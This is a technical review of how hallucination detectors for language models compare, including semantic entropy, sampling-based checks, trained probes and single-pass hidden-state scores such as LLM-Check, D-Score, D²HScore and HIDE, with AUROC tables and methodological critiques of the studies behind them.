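$$s=\max_j\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{contradiction}\mid a_k,\,r_j).$$

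In the earlier example, three of five samples name Canberra, one names Sydney and one names Melbourne. If the main answer is "Canberra", two of the five samples contradict it and the score is about 0.4. If the main answer is "Sydney", four contradict it and the score is about 0.8. Semantic entropy is 0.95 in both cases.

This difference matches the ranking. Of the ten detectors in OpenHalDet that need no training or fitting, the five that use the main answer average between 0.685 and 0.760, while the five that use only the samples average between 0.620 and 0.661. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since the two groups' scores overlap on Llama-3.2-3B.

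### Where the probes are ahead

An average over eight datasets hides large differences between them:

| Dataset | SAPLMA | PRISM | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Semantic entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science, multiple choice) | 0.813 | 0.775 | 0.791 | 0.721 | 0.550 | 0.548 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.679 | 0.685 | 0.509 |
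| TriviaQA | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.920 | 0.709 | 0.730 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.666 | 0.551 | 0.533 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions on a passage) | 0.887 | 0.902 | 0.756 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.734 |
| HotpotQA | 0.717 | 0.799 | 0.643 | 0.644 | 0.612 | 0.557 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.803 | 0.810 | 0.781 | 0.764 | 0.593 | 0.649 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.856 | 0.872 | 0.825 | 0.795 | 0.684 | 0.703 |

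On TriviaQA, SAPLMA, PRISM, perplexity and SelfCheckGPT-NLI score within 0.01 of each other. For Llama-3.2-3B, whose TriviaQA test set has 1,964 answers, the published confidence intervals extend 0.015 to 0.02 on either side of the score, so a difference of 0.01 could be due to chance. An operator whose questions resemble TriviaQA, and who can get token probabilities from the model, would gain almost nothing by collecting labels to train a probe.

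SAPLMA's average is 0.050 higher than perplexity's, but TruthfulQA and SQuAD account for 70% of that difference. SAPLMA leads by an average of 0.02 on the other six datasets, although perplexity is ahead on CommonsenseQA.

Models often repeat the misconceptions in TruthfulQA fluently and consistently, so their wrong answers have low perplexity and their sampled answers agree. The test set is small, with 154 answers for Llama-3.2-3B and probably a similar number here. OpenHalDet chooses each score's orientation on the test data, so a useless score would average about 0.54 on a balanced set of that size. EigenScore's 0.533 and semantic entropy's 0.551 are therefore no evidence that either method works on these questions. The probes' exact lead is also uncertain because the set is small, although SAPLMA, PRISM and the benchmark's "SEP" all score between 0.75 and 0.77.

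SQuAD v2 mixes ordinary reading-comprehension questions with questions that the passage doesn't answer. A model that tries to answer one of the latter may copy a plausible phrase from the passage. Copied text tends to have high probability, so perplexity would be a poor warning sign. A probe trained on SQuAD could learn to recognize unanswerable questions and so score well without judging the answer itself. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results. The best training-free detector on SQuAD is self-evaluation, in which the model looks at the question and answer again, at 0.822.

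EigenScore is at least 0.15 below SAPLMA on every dataset. On average it nearly ties with semantic entropy, but it is 0.12 ahead on SQuAD and 0.18 behind on CommonsenseQA, where its 0.509 is close to chance. Semantic entropy may also be at a disadvantage on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is often a bare letter, which gives an entailment model little meaning to compare. For SelfCheckGPT-NLI, Li and colleagues replace the letter with the text of the option before they run the entailment model, but their description of semantic entropy includes no such step.

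*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports EigenScore results with Llama-3-8B of 0.744 on TriviaQA and 0.675 on CoQA, both within 0.03 of OpenHalDet's figures. In the same study, length-normalized entropy, computed from a single answer, scored 0.727 and 0.686. Both methods average 0.64 over the study's six question-answering datasets, so EigenScore's extra samples gave no average improvement over a score that needs only token probabilities.

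### HaluBench: the same signals with and without labels

PARALLAX reports a much larger lead for the probes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested the methods with Llama-3.3-70B on 500 answers from HaluBench, half of them correct. Their own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.915 and SAPLMA scored 0.911. SelfCheckGPT-NLI scored 0.54, and EigenScore, which they list as INSIDE, scored 0.50.

Several of the supervised methods use nearly the same raw material as a training-free one, so the results give a rough idea of how much the labels add:

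| Raw material | Fixed formula | Classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.56 (mean log-probability) | 0.76 (DRIFT-logp) |
| Variation in hidden states over ten completions | 0.50 (EigenScore) | 0.82 (activation variance) |
| Change in hidden states between upper layers | 0.31 (HalluShift) | 0.91 (DRIFT) |

The classifiers also have more inputs. HalluShift reduces the change between two layers to one number, while DRIFT has 49,164 inputs from four layers. So the table doesn't isolate the effect of labels, but it does suggest that the fixed formulas discard information that a classifier can use. (The paper's cost table lists DRIFT-logp as needing no labels, but its description of the method has a logistic classifier, which does need them.)

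Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that established methods such as MIND, HaloScope and semantic entropy probes perform near chance on HaluBench, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.62, but their main table gives 0.67 for all three. With 250 right and 250 wrong answers, the AUROC of a useless score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.026, so 0.67 is well above chance. The AUROCs of the label-free methods range from 0.31 to 0.68, all below the 0.77 in the main table for the control that uses only the answer's text.

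The probes' score is less certain than the published interval implies. The interval for DRIFT is 0.889 to 0.938, about the width expected from 500 test answers. But the paper describes a 20% test split, which would leave 100 answers and an interval of roughly 0.86 to 0.97. The evaluation may have used cross-validation or included training answers. Another table in the paper gives only 0.804 for DRIFT trained and tested on HaluBench, though even this is well above every label-free method.

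HaluBench is a poor test of sampling methods because other models wrote at least some of its answers. The spread of Llama-3.3-70B's ten samples reflects that model's own uncertainty, which may have little to do with whether another model's answer is right. SelfCheckGPT-NLI avoids part of this problem because it compares the samples with the given answer, but it scored only 0.54.

The activation-variance classifier's score of 0.82 suggests that PARALLAX's ten completions differed, although the paper's stated temperature of 0 implies that they were identical. Identical completions would have had no variation in their hidden states for the classifier to learn from. If the completions did differ, EigenScore's 0.50 must have another cause, possibly the mismatch between samples and answers or a fault in the code.

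### A study in which semantic entropy wins

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, reached a different ranking. They studied selective prediction, in which a system shows an answer only if the answer's risk score is below a threshold. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and used 700 for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing. The model wrote one answer to each question at temperature 0.1, and a judge model labelled it. The model also wrote ten more answers at temperature 1 for semantic entropy.

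They trained two logistic probes. One predicts whether the answer will be correct. The other is a true semantic entropy probe, with the median as the line between high and low entropy. Both use the hidden state of the last token before the answer begins, so neither has any information about what the model went on to write. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Detector | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | MedicalQA (medical exams) |
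|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| Correctness probe | 0.813 | 0.669 | 0.642 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.626 |
| Mean negative log-probability | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.690 |

(The last row ranks answers exactly as perplexity does.)

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scores 0.071 higher than the correctness probe and 0.161 higher than the semantic entropy probe, which is trained to imitate it. With 150 test questions, of which the model got about 54 wrong, the bootstrap standard deviations are about 0.03 to 0.04, so the lead over the semantic entropy probe is solid but the lead over the correctness probe is only suggestive. On MedicalQA, where the model answered only 22% of the questions correctly, the four methods are too close to rank.

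AUROC doesn't measure how closely a threshold holds the error rate to a target on new questions. To test this, Phillips and colleagues chose thresholds intended to hold the error rate among displayed answers to a target between 5% and 30%, then measured the error rate on the test questions. With Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the error rate differed from the target by an average of 4.1 percentage points for semantic entropy, 7.3 for each probe and 18.1 for the log-probability score. On BioASQ, the average difference was 7.3 points for semantic entropy and 26.3 for the correctness probe. On MedicalQA, every method missed the target by more than 30 points, so an operator who set a 10% limit there could not have relied on an error rate close to it.

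The study mainly proposes combining an entropy score with the correctness probe by feeding both scores into a second logistic regression. Phillips and colleagues write that this consistently improves AUROC on all three datasets. Their detailed results support that claim for the log-probability score and the semantic entropy probe, but not for semantic entropy itself. With Llama-3.2-3B, adding the correctness probe lowered semantic entropy's AUROC on all three datasets, for example from 0.884 to 0.863 on TriviaQA. On average across the study's four models, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC by 0.013 on TriviaQA but lowered it by 0.016 on BioASQ and 0.011 on MedicalQA.

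The training procedure may be the reason. Phillips and colleagues trained the second regression on the probe's scores for the same 700 questions they had used to train the probe. A probe with thousands of inputs can fit 700 questions very closely, so it looks more reliable on those questions than it is on new ones, and the regression gives it too much weight. They acknowledge this bias but call it mild. Training the second regression on questions not used to train the probe would remove the bias.

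### Why studies disagree about semantic entropy

OpenHalDet also has results for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, and there semantic entropy scores 0.791, against 0.884 in the study by Phillips and colleagues. The gap of 0.093 is more than three times the standard deviation that the two test sets would produce, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The earlier comparison between OpenHalDet and *The Illusion of Progress*, which used Llama-3.1-8B, shows the same pattern:

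| Detector, on TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B, selective-prediction study | Llama-3.2-3B, OpenHalDet | Llama-3.1-8B, *The Illusion of Progress* | Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHalDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity or equivalent | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Correctness probe | 0.81 | 0.83 (SAPLMA) | Not listed | 0.92 (SAPLMA) |

OpenHalDet uses five samples per question, and the other two studies use ten. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, five samples miss it with probability $0.9^5\approx0.59$ and ten with probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that such misses make the discrete version of semantic entropy too low, and proposes a correction based on an estimate of how many meanings the samples have missed.

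An underestimate lowers AUROC only if it changes how the questions are ranked, and the measured effect is small. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) tested discrete semantic entropy with eight models on six tasks, including trivia, multiple choice and arithmetic. The average AUROC was 0.733 with three samples, 0.765 with five and 0.784 with ten. Going from five samples to ten added about 0.02, roughly a fifth of the gap to be explained.

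Even that gain seems to come largely from breaking ties. Five samples allow only seven combinations of group sizes, compared with 42 for ten samples, so many questions get exactly the same entropy with five. When Chejarla used the model's stated confidence to break ties, going from five samples to ten added only 0.005 to AUROC. OpenHalDet's likelihood weights already break many ties, so doubling its samples might add less than 0.02. In Chejarla's tests, replacing some of the samples with answers from a different model family helped more, raising AUROC by 0.017 to 0.040 with the same number of samples.

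The entailment test used to cluster answers can fail when they differ in length. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes the same failure on the question about Australia's capital. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details. The short answer doesn't entail those details, so the test put the samples in separate groups and the entropy was close to its maximum.

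Hoche and colleagues replaced the entailment model with an encoder they trained to compare two answers in light of the question. The best method using this encoder reached a mean AUROC of 0.76 over 18 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.68 for the strongest method without it. The encoder learned from answers that a judge model had marked right or wrong, so the improved method now needs labelled data, although the labels came from a dataset not used in the tests.

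Clustering works much better when answers are short. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an audit of groups formed by DeBERTa, a large entailment model. A judge model checked the groups, people reviewed its judgments, and 94% of the clustering was correct. Most errors were wordy refusals that meant the same thing but were placed in separate groups.

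Phillips and colleagues also use DeBERTa and count samples, whereas OpenHalDet uses a substitute entailment model and likelihood weights. A comparison within OpenHalDet gives a rough idea of how much these changes lower semantic entropy's score. Lexical similarity, which measures how many words the sampled answers share and uses no entailment model, scores 0.825 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.791 for semantic entropy from the same five samples. With Llama-3.1-8B the scores are 0.759 and 0.709. Semantic entropy is meant to improve on word overlap, so it should not score 0.03 to 0.05 lower on short factual answers. OpenHalDet's clustering or weighting probably reduces its score by at least that much.

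*Training-set size* affects only the probes and explains little. OpenHalDet's split implies about 5,900 training answers for TriviaQA, more than eight times the 700 that Phillips and colleagues used. Yet SAPLMA scores 0.827 in OpenHalDet, barely above the 0.813 of Phillips and colleagues' correctness probe. The best probe in OpenHalDet on this model and dataset is MIND, at 0.860. Semantic entropy's 0.884 would beat that only narrowly, so giving the probes more data and access to the answer might have erased its lead, though it would not have changed semantic entropy's own score.

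These three causes cannot explain the perplexity results, because perplexity uses no samples, clustering or training. Perplexity scores 0.83 in OpenHalDet, while the equivalent measure scores 0.66 in the study by Phillips and colleagues. This difference is larger than the one for semantic entropy and in the opposite direction. The studies must therefore differ in the answers the model wrote, or in which answers count as wrong.

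The different rules for refusals could explain both reversals. Phillips and colleagues label every answer as either correct or incorrect, so refusals probably count as errors, as they do in *The Illusion of Progress*. That would lower perplexity's AUROC, as described earlier, but could raise semantic entropy's. If the refusals are wordy and varied, the entailment model tends to put them in separate groups, which raises their entropy. The clustering error found in the audit would then make semantic entropy look better. Anyone with the stored answers could check this by removing the refusals and recomputing both AUROCs.

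OpenHalDet's results for Llama-3.1-8B have another oddity. On TriviaQA, all five training-free detectors that use the main answer score 0.05 to 0.12 higher with this model than with Llama-3.2-3B, while all five that use only the samples score 0.07 to 0.10 lower. The larger model's samples may have come from a different prompt or different settings than its main answers, which would make the samples a poor guide to whether the main answer is right. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues describe the same prompt for both.

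These doubts affect semantic entropy's rank much more than EigenScore's. OpenHalDet's EigenScore results agree with those of *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, but its semantic entropy results are well below those of both studies that used ten samples. *The Illusion of Progress* tested the two methods on NQ-Open with a model as judge, and semantic entropy scored about 0.06 higher than EigenScore for both models tested. The tie at 0.62 in OpenHalDet is therefore more likely due to a weak version of semantic entropy than to strong performance by EigenScore.

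## Single-pass geometric scores: their authors' tests and independent re-tests

Single-pass geometric scores need neither extra samples nor labelled training data. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen since 2024, and these usually beat the alternatives in the papers that introduce them. In independent tests, the best-known one, the LLM-Check hidden score, performed close to chance on question answering unless the prompt included examples. The newer scores have had little independent testing.

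### LLM-Check

Besides the hidden score, which measures the volume of the token vectors, LLM-Check has an attention score. This uses the weight $A^{i}_{jj}$ that attention head $i$ gives to token $j$ when it processes token $j$ itself. It averages the logarithm of this weight over the $m$ tokens and $n$ heads of a layer:

$$\mathrm{AS}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log A^{i}_{jj}.$$

The hidden score never had a large lead. On FAVA-Annotation, a set of language-model outputs in which people marked the errors, Raimondi and colleagues list a hidden-score AUROC of 0.584 with Llama-2-7B and 0.582 with Vicuna-7B, against 0.532 and 0.540 for perplexity. Sriramanan and colleagues reported attention-score results of about 0.72 with the same two models, apparently on the same dataset, so attention was the stronger of their two signals.

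*The Illusion of Progress*, the relabelling study described earlier, includes the hidden score under the name LogDet. These are average AUROCs over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, with a model as judge:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, no examples in prompt | Mistral-7B, no examples | Llama-3.1-8B, five examples | Mistral-7B, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check hidden score | 0.520 | 0.544 | 0.648 | 0.641 |
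| Answer length | 0.643 | 0.644 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.570 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.773 | 0.732 |

The hidden score does much better when the prompt contains examples, so "close to chance" describes only the setting without them. But the length of the answer is a better detector in all four columns, and it needs no extra computation. Even 0.520 may be too high, because none of the more than 200 AUROCs in the study's main result tables is below 0.50, which suggests that the researchers chose each score's orientation on the test data.

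Yeats and colleagues tested the same score on answers they generated from templates, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438". Llama-3.1-8B read these answers but did not write them. They made wrong answers by changing the number. For the largest errors, the hidden score reached 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on the years of historical events and 0.53 on counting how often a word appears. With the three topics mixed, it was 0.57.

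The drop comes from differences between topics. Typical volume differs more between history and multiplication answers than between right and wrong answers within either topic, so a single threshold mostly separates topics. These figures are also optimistic because they are for the best layer in each case, which was layer 30 for multiplication, 16 for history and 14 for counting.

Yeats and colleagues also tested other kinds of bad answer. On the mixed set, the hidden score detected answers to the wrong question with an AUROC of 0.94. For answers that repeated themselves with a different number each time, the AUROC was 0.03, meaning these contradictory answers almost always scored lower than the correct ones. Repeated words probably have nearly parallel hidden states, so they add little volume, and averaging over the extra tokens lowers the score. Relevance and repetition therefore affect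 the score far more than a wrong fact does.

They also propose a repair, which replaces the number in the answer with six nearby numbers, computes the hidden score for each altered version, and measures how many standard deviations the original score lies from their mean. For the smallest errors on the mixed set, this raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. The method requires locating the checkable fact and choosing replacements for it, which is easy for a whole number and hard for most sentences. It also needs seven passes over each answer instead of one. When a wrong number is only slightly off, one of the six alternatives may be the right answer, which would make the test unusually easy.

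Published accounts differ on whether high or low attention scores indicate hallucination. Yeats and colleagues associate hallucinations with higher scores. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes high self-attention as a sign of coherent reasoning and low self-attention as the possible warning sign. That study uses a balanced validation set to choose the layer and threshold for both LLM-Check scores.

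### D-Score

Raimondi and colleagues introduced D-Score in July 2026 as an improvement on the hidden score. It also starts from the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer, but it counts directions instead of measuring volume. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of the hidden-state matrix, then

$$D_\tau=\#\Big\{i:\ \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i}\le\tau\Big\},$$

which is the number of singular values within a factor $\tau$ of the largest. (The paper's introduction prints the inequality the wrong way round.) A high count is the warning sign.

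Suppose a true text of five tokens has singular values 100, 40, 15, 8 and 4, and $\tau=5$. The cut-off is $100/5=20$, two values reach it, and the D-Score is 2. If a false version of the text has singular values 100, 40, 25, 8 and 2, three values reach the cut-off and the D-Score rises to 3. The hidden score falls from 5.79 to 5.71, because it adds up logarithms and halving the smallest value lowers the sum by more than the rise from 15 to 25 increases it. D-Score ignores directions that are small compared with the largest, and it doesn't change if all the hidden states double in length.

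D-Score is based on the idea that when a model processes a claim that contradicts its stored information, it represents both the claim and some evidence against it. Raimondi and colleagues prove that if this evidence lies in directions perpendicular to everything else, and $q$ of those directions are strong enough to reach the cut-off, the count rises by at least $q$. The proof is short, and its conclusion almost follows from the definition. Experiments are needed to test whether false claims actually add such directions.

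These are the AUROCs on FAVA-Annotation:

| Model | Perplexity | LLM-Check hidden score | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.532 | 0.584 | 0.629 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.532 | 0.571 | 0.670 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.540 | 0.582 | 0.639 |

D-Score's largest gain over the hidden score is 0.099, with Llama-3-8B. At a threshold that falsely flags about 5% of the correct texts, D-Score detects 18% of the hallucinated ones and the hidden score detects 11%.

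The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 334 texts, half of them hallucinated. With that many texts, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Raimondi and colleagues say that an operator should choose the layer on separate data, but they report results for the layer that did best. If this choice amounted to ten independent tries, the best result of a useless score would average about 0.55. D-Score is well above that with all three models, so it probably detects something. Its lead of 0.044 over the hidden score with Llama-2-7B is much less certain. A map of results for Llama-3-8B shows similar AUROCs over a broad range of layers and values of $\tau$, which is some evidence that the 0.670 isn't a fluke of one setting.

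The baselines are a bigger problem. For perplexity and two entropy scores, the AUROC, accuracy and detection rate are identical for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Two different models would almost never match on all nine figures, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The table also omits LLM-Check's attention score. If that score's 0.72 comes from FAVA-Annotation, D-Score is lower by about 0.09 with Llama-2-7B and 0.08 with Vicuna-7B, so it does not outperform the alternatives as claimed.

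On the RAGTruth summaries, D-Score reaches 0.573 to 0.615 and the hidden score 0.519 to 0.550. With Llama-3-8B, however, the hidden score catches more hallucinations at a 5% false-alarm rate (15.8% against 12.9%), which contradicts the paper's claim that D-Score improves every metric on these summaries.

Raimondi and colleagues also tested whether D-Score works best on errors the model can recognize. They asked each model directly whether a text contained a hallucination and, of the hallucinated texts, kept only those it flagged. D-Score's AUROC rose to 0.725 with Llama-3-8B and to 0.655 with Vicuna-7B, but stayed at 0.63 with Llama-2-7B. The subset should still contain nearly all of the 167 correct texts, but its reported total size for Llama-3-8B is 118, so it is unclear what the 0.725 measures.

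The paper also lists semantic entropy and probing classifiers among the baselines that future work should add. It notes that D-Score may partly reflect length, because a longer text allows a higher count, and recommends testing on texts of similar length.

### Scores that treat low spread as the warning

Some scores measure how hidden states change across layers. Chain-of-Embedding averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each layer and measures how much this average changes in size and direction from layer to layer. Its two versions, CoE-R and CoE-C, combine these changes differently.

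Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D²HScore*, add a measure of spread within each layer. Let $h_l^t$ be the hidden state of answer token $t$ at layer $l$, and $c_l$ the average over the answer's $T$ tokens. The dispersion is the mean distance from that average,

$$D_l=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_l^t-c_l\rVert,$$

averaged over all layers. The other half of the score, called drift, uses only the tokens that receive the most attention from the final token. It averages their hidden states at each layer and measures how far this average moves between neighboring layers. D²HScore rescales both halves to run from 0 to 1 and gives them equal weight.

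A low D²HScore suggests a hallucination. According to Ding and colleagues, the hidden states of a faithful answer are varied, while those of a hallucinated answer collapse into a tight cluster. LLM-Check and D-Score assume the opposite. Both assumptions could be right on their own data, because D²HScore uses absolute distances between answer tokens and D-Score counts relative directions over the whole text. But if either direction can be plausibly explained, an operator can't tell from the theory which end of the scale to distrust.

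Ding and colleagues tested D²HScore on school mathematics (GSM8K), university-level theorems (TheoremQA), exam questions (MMLU) and reading comprehension (Belebele), with four models on each, and ran a smaller multilingual test. The seven baselines were the two versions of Chain-of-Embedding (CoE) and five scores computed from the model's output probabilities or the raw values behind them. D²HScore beat the best baseline in 14 of the 16 main comparisons. The median lead was about 0.02, but the lead varied widely, from 0.25 on TheoremQA with a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning to 0.001 on GSM8K with the Llama version. Both losses were on MMLU, to CoE-R with Llama-2-7B and to an output-based score with Llama-3.1-8B.

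Chain-of-Embedding was the strongest baseline in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but the better version, CoE-C or CoE-R, changed from case to case, so someone without labels would not know which to use. With Qwen1.5-7B on GSM8K, CoE-C scored 0.71 and CoE-R scored 0.43, which is below chance.

The detectors may have earned their highest scores by separating finished answers from unfinished ones. With DeepSeek's Llama model, D²HScore reached 0.93 on MMLU and 0.98 on Belebele, but perplexity also reached 0.88 and 0.92. With the other three models, perplexity scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on MMLU. Ding and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which reasoning models often exceed, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong because it contains no final choice. An operator could find unfinished answers by checking whether the model stopped before the limit.

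In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues compute the cosine similarity $s^{(l)}$ between each token's hidden state at layer $l$ and its hidden state at the last layer $L$. They then find the layer $k$ where the curve of similarity against layer number bends most sharply. A token counts as confident if the similarity varies little before the bend and climbs steeply after it. The average slope after the bend is $(1-s^{(k)})/(L-k)$, since the similarity at the last layer is always 1. The answer's score is a weighted sum over its tokens.

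Of the four single-pass papers here, only the one by Bu and colleagues lists semantic entropy as a baseline. They report an AUROC 0.03 to 0.08 higher than strong baselines. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their score leads semantic entropy by 0.03 to 0.06 on four question-answering datasets, and leads the best baseline on each dataset by 0.006 to 0.033. On GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached 0.714, compared with 0.603 for semantic entropy.

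### HIDE and the length of the answer

HIDE, by Chatterjee and colleagues, is based on the idea that a hallucinated answer loses its connection to the prompt. The method picks up to 20 key tokens from the prompt and the same number, $n$, from the answer, and takes their hidden states at the middle layer. It builds a matrix $K$ of the similarities among the prompt tokens and a matrix $M$ of the similarities among the answer tokens, using $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$ as the similarity and setting the diagonals to zero. The score adapts a standard measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

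$$s=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\mathrm{tr}(KM)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}M\mathbf 1)}{n^2}-\frac{2}{n}\mathbf 1^{\top}KM\mathbf 1\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. A low score is the warning.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested HIDE with six models on SQuAD, the reading-comprehension set RACE, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The baselines were perplexity, an "energy" score from the model's raw outputs, length-normalized entropy, the word overlap between sampled answers, and EigenScore with five samples. In relative terms, HIDE's average AUROC was about 29% higher than that of the best single-pass baseline and about 3% higher than that of the best sampling method. With the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, HIDE scored 0.80 on SQuAD, about 0.08 above EigenScore. It did badly on TriviaQA with the Llama models, scoring 0.66 with the base Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.81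 for EigenScore.

The formula has a flaw that could explain most of these results. If $\gamma$ is so small that every similarity is close to 1, the three terms in the bracket become $n(n-1)$, $(n-1)^2$ and $-2(n-1)^2$, and the score reduces to

$$s=\frac{n-1}{n^2}.$$

The score now depends only on $n$, not on the hidden states. Here $n$ is the length of the answer in tokens, up to 20, provided the prompt is at least as long. The score is 0.25 for two tokens, 0.16 for five and 0.05 for twenty, so HIDE would flag long answers.

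The paper's figures indicate that this happened. On SQuAD and Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, the usual form of the criterion, which is zero when all similarities are equal, never exceeded $3\times10^{-11}$, while HIDE's adapted score ran from 0 to 0.25, exactly the range of $(n-1)/n^2$. The paper also lists the best threshold for each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. To two decimals, every threshold is a value that $(n-1)/n^2$ can take, and none is 0.13, 0.15, 0.17 or 0.18, which it can't take.

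A score that depends only on length would also explain why the choice of layer made almost no difference, which Chatterjee and colleagues present as robustness. It accounts for the failure on TriviaQA, where a one-token answer such as "Greece" has $n=1$ and scores 0, the value that most strongly indicates hallucination. The paper describes this problem and suggests using perplexity for such answers.

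Answer length can still get the top score on a benchmark labelled with ROUGE, as described earlier. The HIDE paper's main results use labels based on ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5, or on the similarity of sentence embeddings, which extra words can also lower. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answer length alone averaged 0.79 with Llama and 0.91 with Mistral under ROUGE labels, but only 0.64 with either model under a judge's labels. The HIDE paper has no length baseline, and until someone runs one on the same answers, its results are not evidence that hidden states reveal a break between prompt and answer.

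### Effective rank, with ten answers

Effective rank, which compares several sampled answers, makes a useful contrast. Wang and colleagues, whose paper dates from October 2025, drew ten answers per question from three models and used the middle-layer hidden state of each answer's last token. They compared effective rank with EigenScore, both versions of semantic entropy, length-normalized entropy and a prompt that asks the model to check itself. These are the AUROCs for the main rivals:

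| Model | Effective rank, SQuAD | Discrete semantic entropy, SQuAD | Effective rank, four-dataset average | Discrete semantic entropy, average | EigenScore, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.764 | 0.759 | 0.762 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.747 | 0.752 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.777 | 0.775 | 0.771 |

Effective rank comes first in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but its average lead over the best baseline is never more than 0.003. Semantic entropy beats it on SQuAD with two of the three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that hidden states track uncertainty less reliably when a task requires understanding a text than when it requires recalling a fact.

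They also labelled the answers with ROUGE-L. When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced such labels with a judge's, EigenScore went from slightly ahead of semantic entropy to clearly behind it. A lead of 0.003 could easily disappear in the same way. That paper's own "eRank" score does not directly check Wang and colleagues' work, because the paper describes a low rank as the sign of hallucination.

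Wang and colleagues also tried a single-answer version. They computed the effective rank of the hidden states over every three consecutive layers and averaged the results. The average was about 1.9 for almost every answer, right or wrong, and the AUROC was about 0.57. They attribute this to the randomness of generation, which they say affects the hidden states of any one answer more than the model's lack of knowledge does. Sampling several answers reveals the lack of knowledge because the answers then diverge in meaning. Their mathematical argument for this depends on assumptions about the model that they call tendencies, so it gives a reason to expect single-pass scores to perform poorly but doesn't prove that they must.

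### Which baselines each paper ran

| Score | Token-probability baseline | Earlier geometric score | Semantic entropy | Supervised probe | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIDE | Yes | EigenScore | No | No | Similarity to a reference answer |
| D²HScore | Yes | Chain-of-Embedding | No | No | Exact match |
| Bu and colleagues' score | Yes | No | Yes | No | Similarity to a reference answer |
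| D-Score | Yes | LLM-Check hidden score | No | No | Human annotation |
| Effective rank (ten answers) | Yes | EigenScore | Yes | No | ROUGE-L |

None of the five winning comparisons includes a supervised probe. Chatterjee and colleagues say they compare HIDE only with other training-free methods because HIDE itself needs no training. That choice is reasonable for readers who have no labels and can't get any, but the results don't show how much accuracy those readers give up by not using a probe.

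*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) compared LLM-Check's attention score with a trained classifier whose inputs are eigenvalues computed from the same attention weights. With Llama-3.1-8B on six question-answering datasets, including TriviaQA, SQuAD and TruthfulQA, the attention score reached at most 0.67, while the classifier, which had access to all the layers, reached at least 0.78 on every dataset.

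## Results on summarization, document-grounded and long answers

Every kind of detector does worse on summaries than on short answers, and semantic entropy and EigenScore fall to about chance. The two large benchmarks contradict each other on answers based on supplied documents. OpenHalDet reports AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.84 for the best probe on each model, while PARALLAX finds almost nothing above chance.

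### Why these tasks are harder

When a model works from a source text, a true statement can count as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it. For example, a summary of an article about a company's new factory in Leeds might add that the company was founded in 1987, a correct date that the article doesn't mention. If the model learned the date well in training, it assigns the date a high probability and repeats it in many samples. Perplexity, semantic entropy and EigenScore all rely on uncertainty to detect hallucinations, so they may miss this one.

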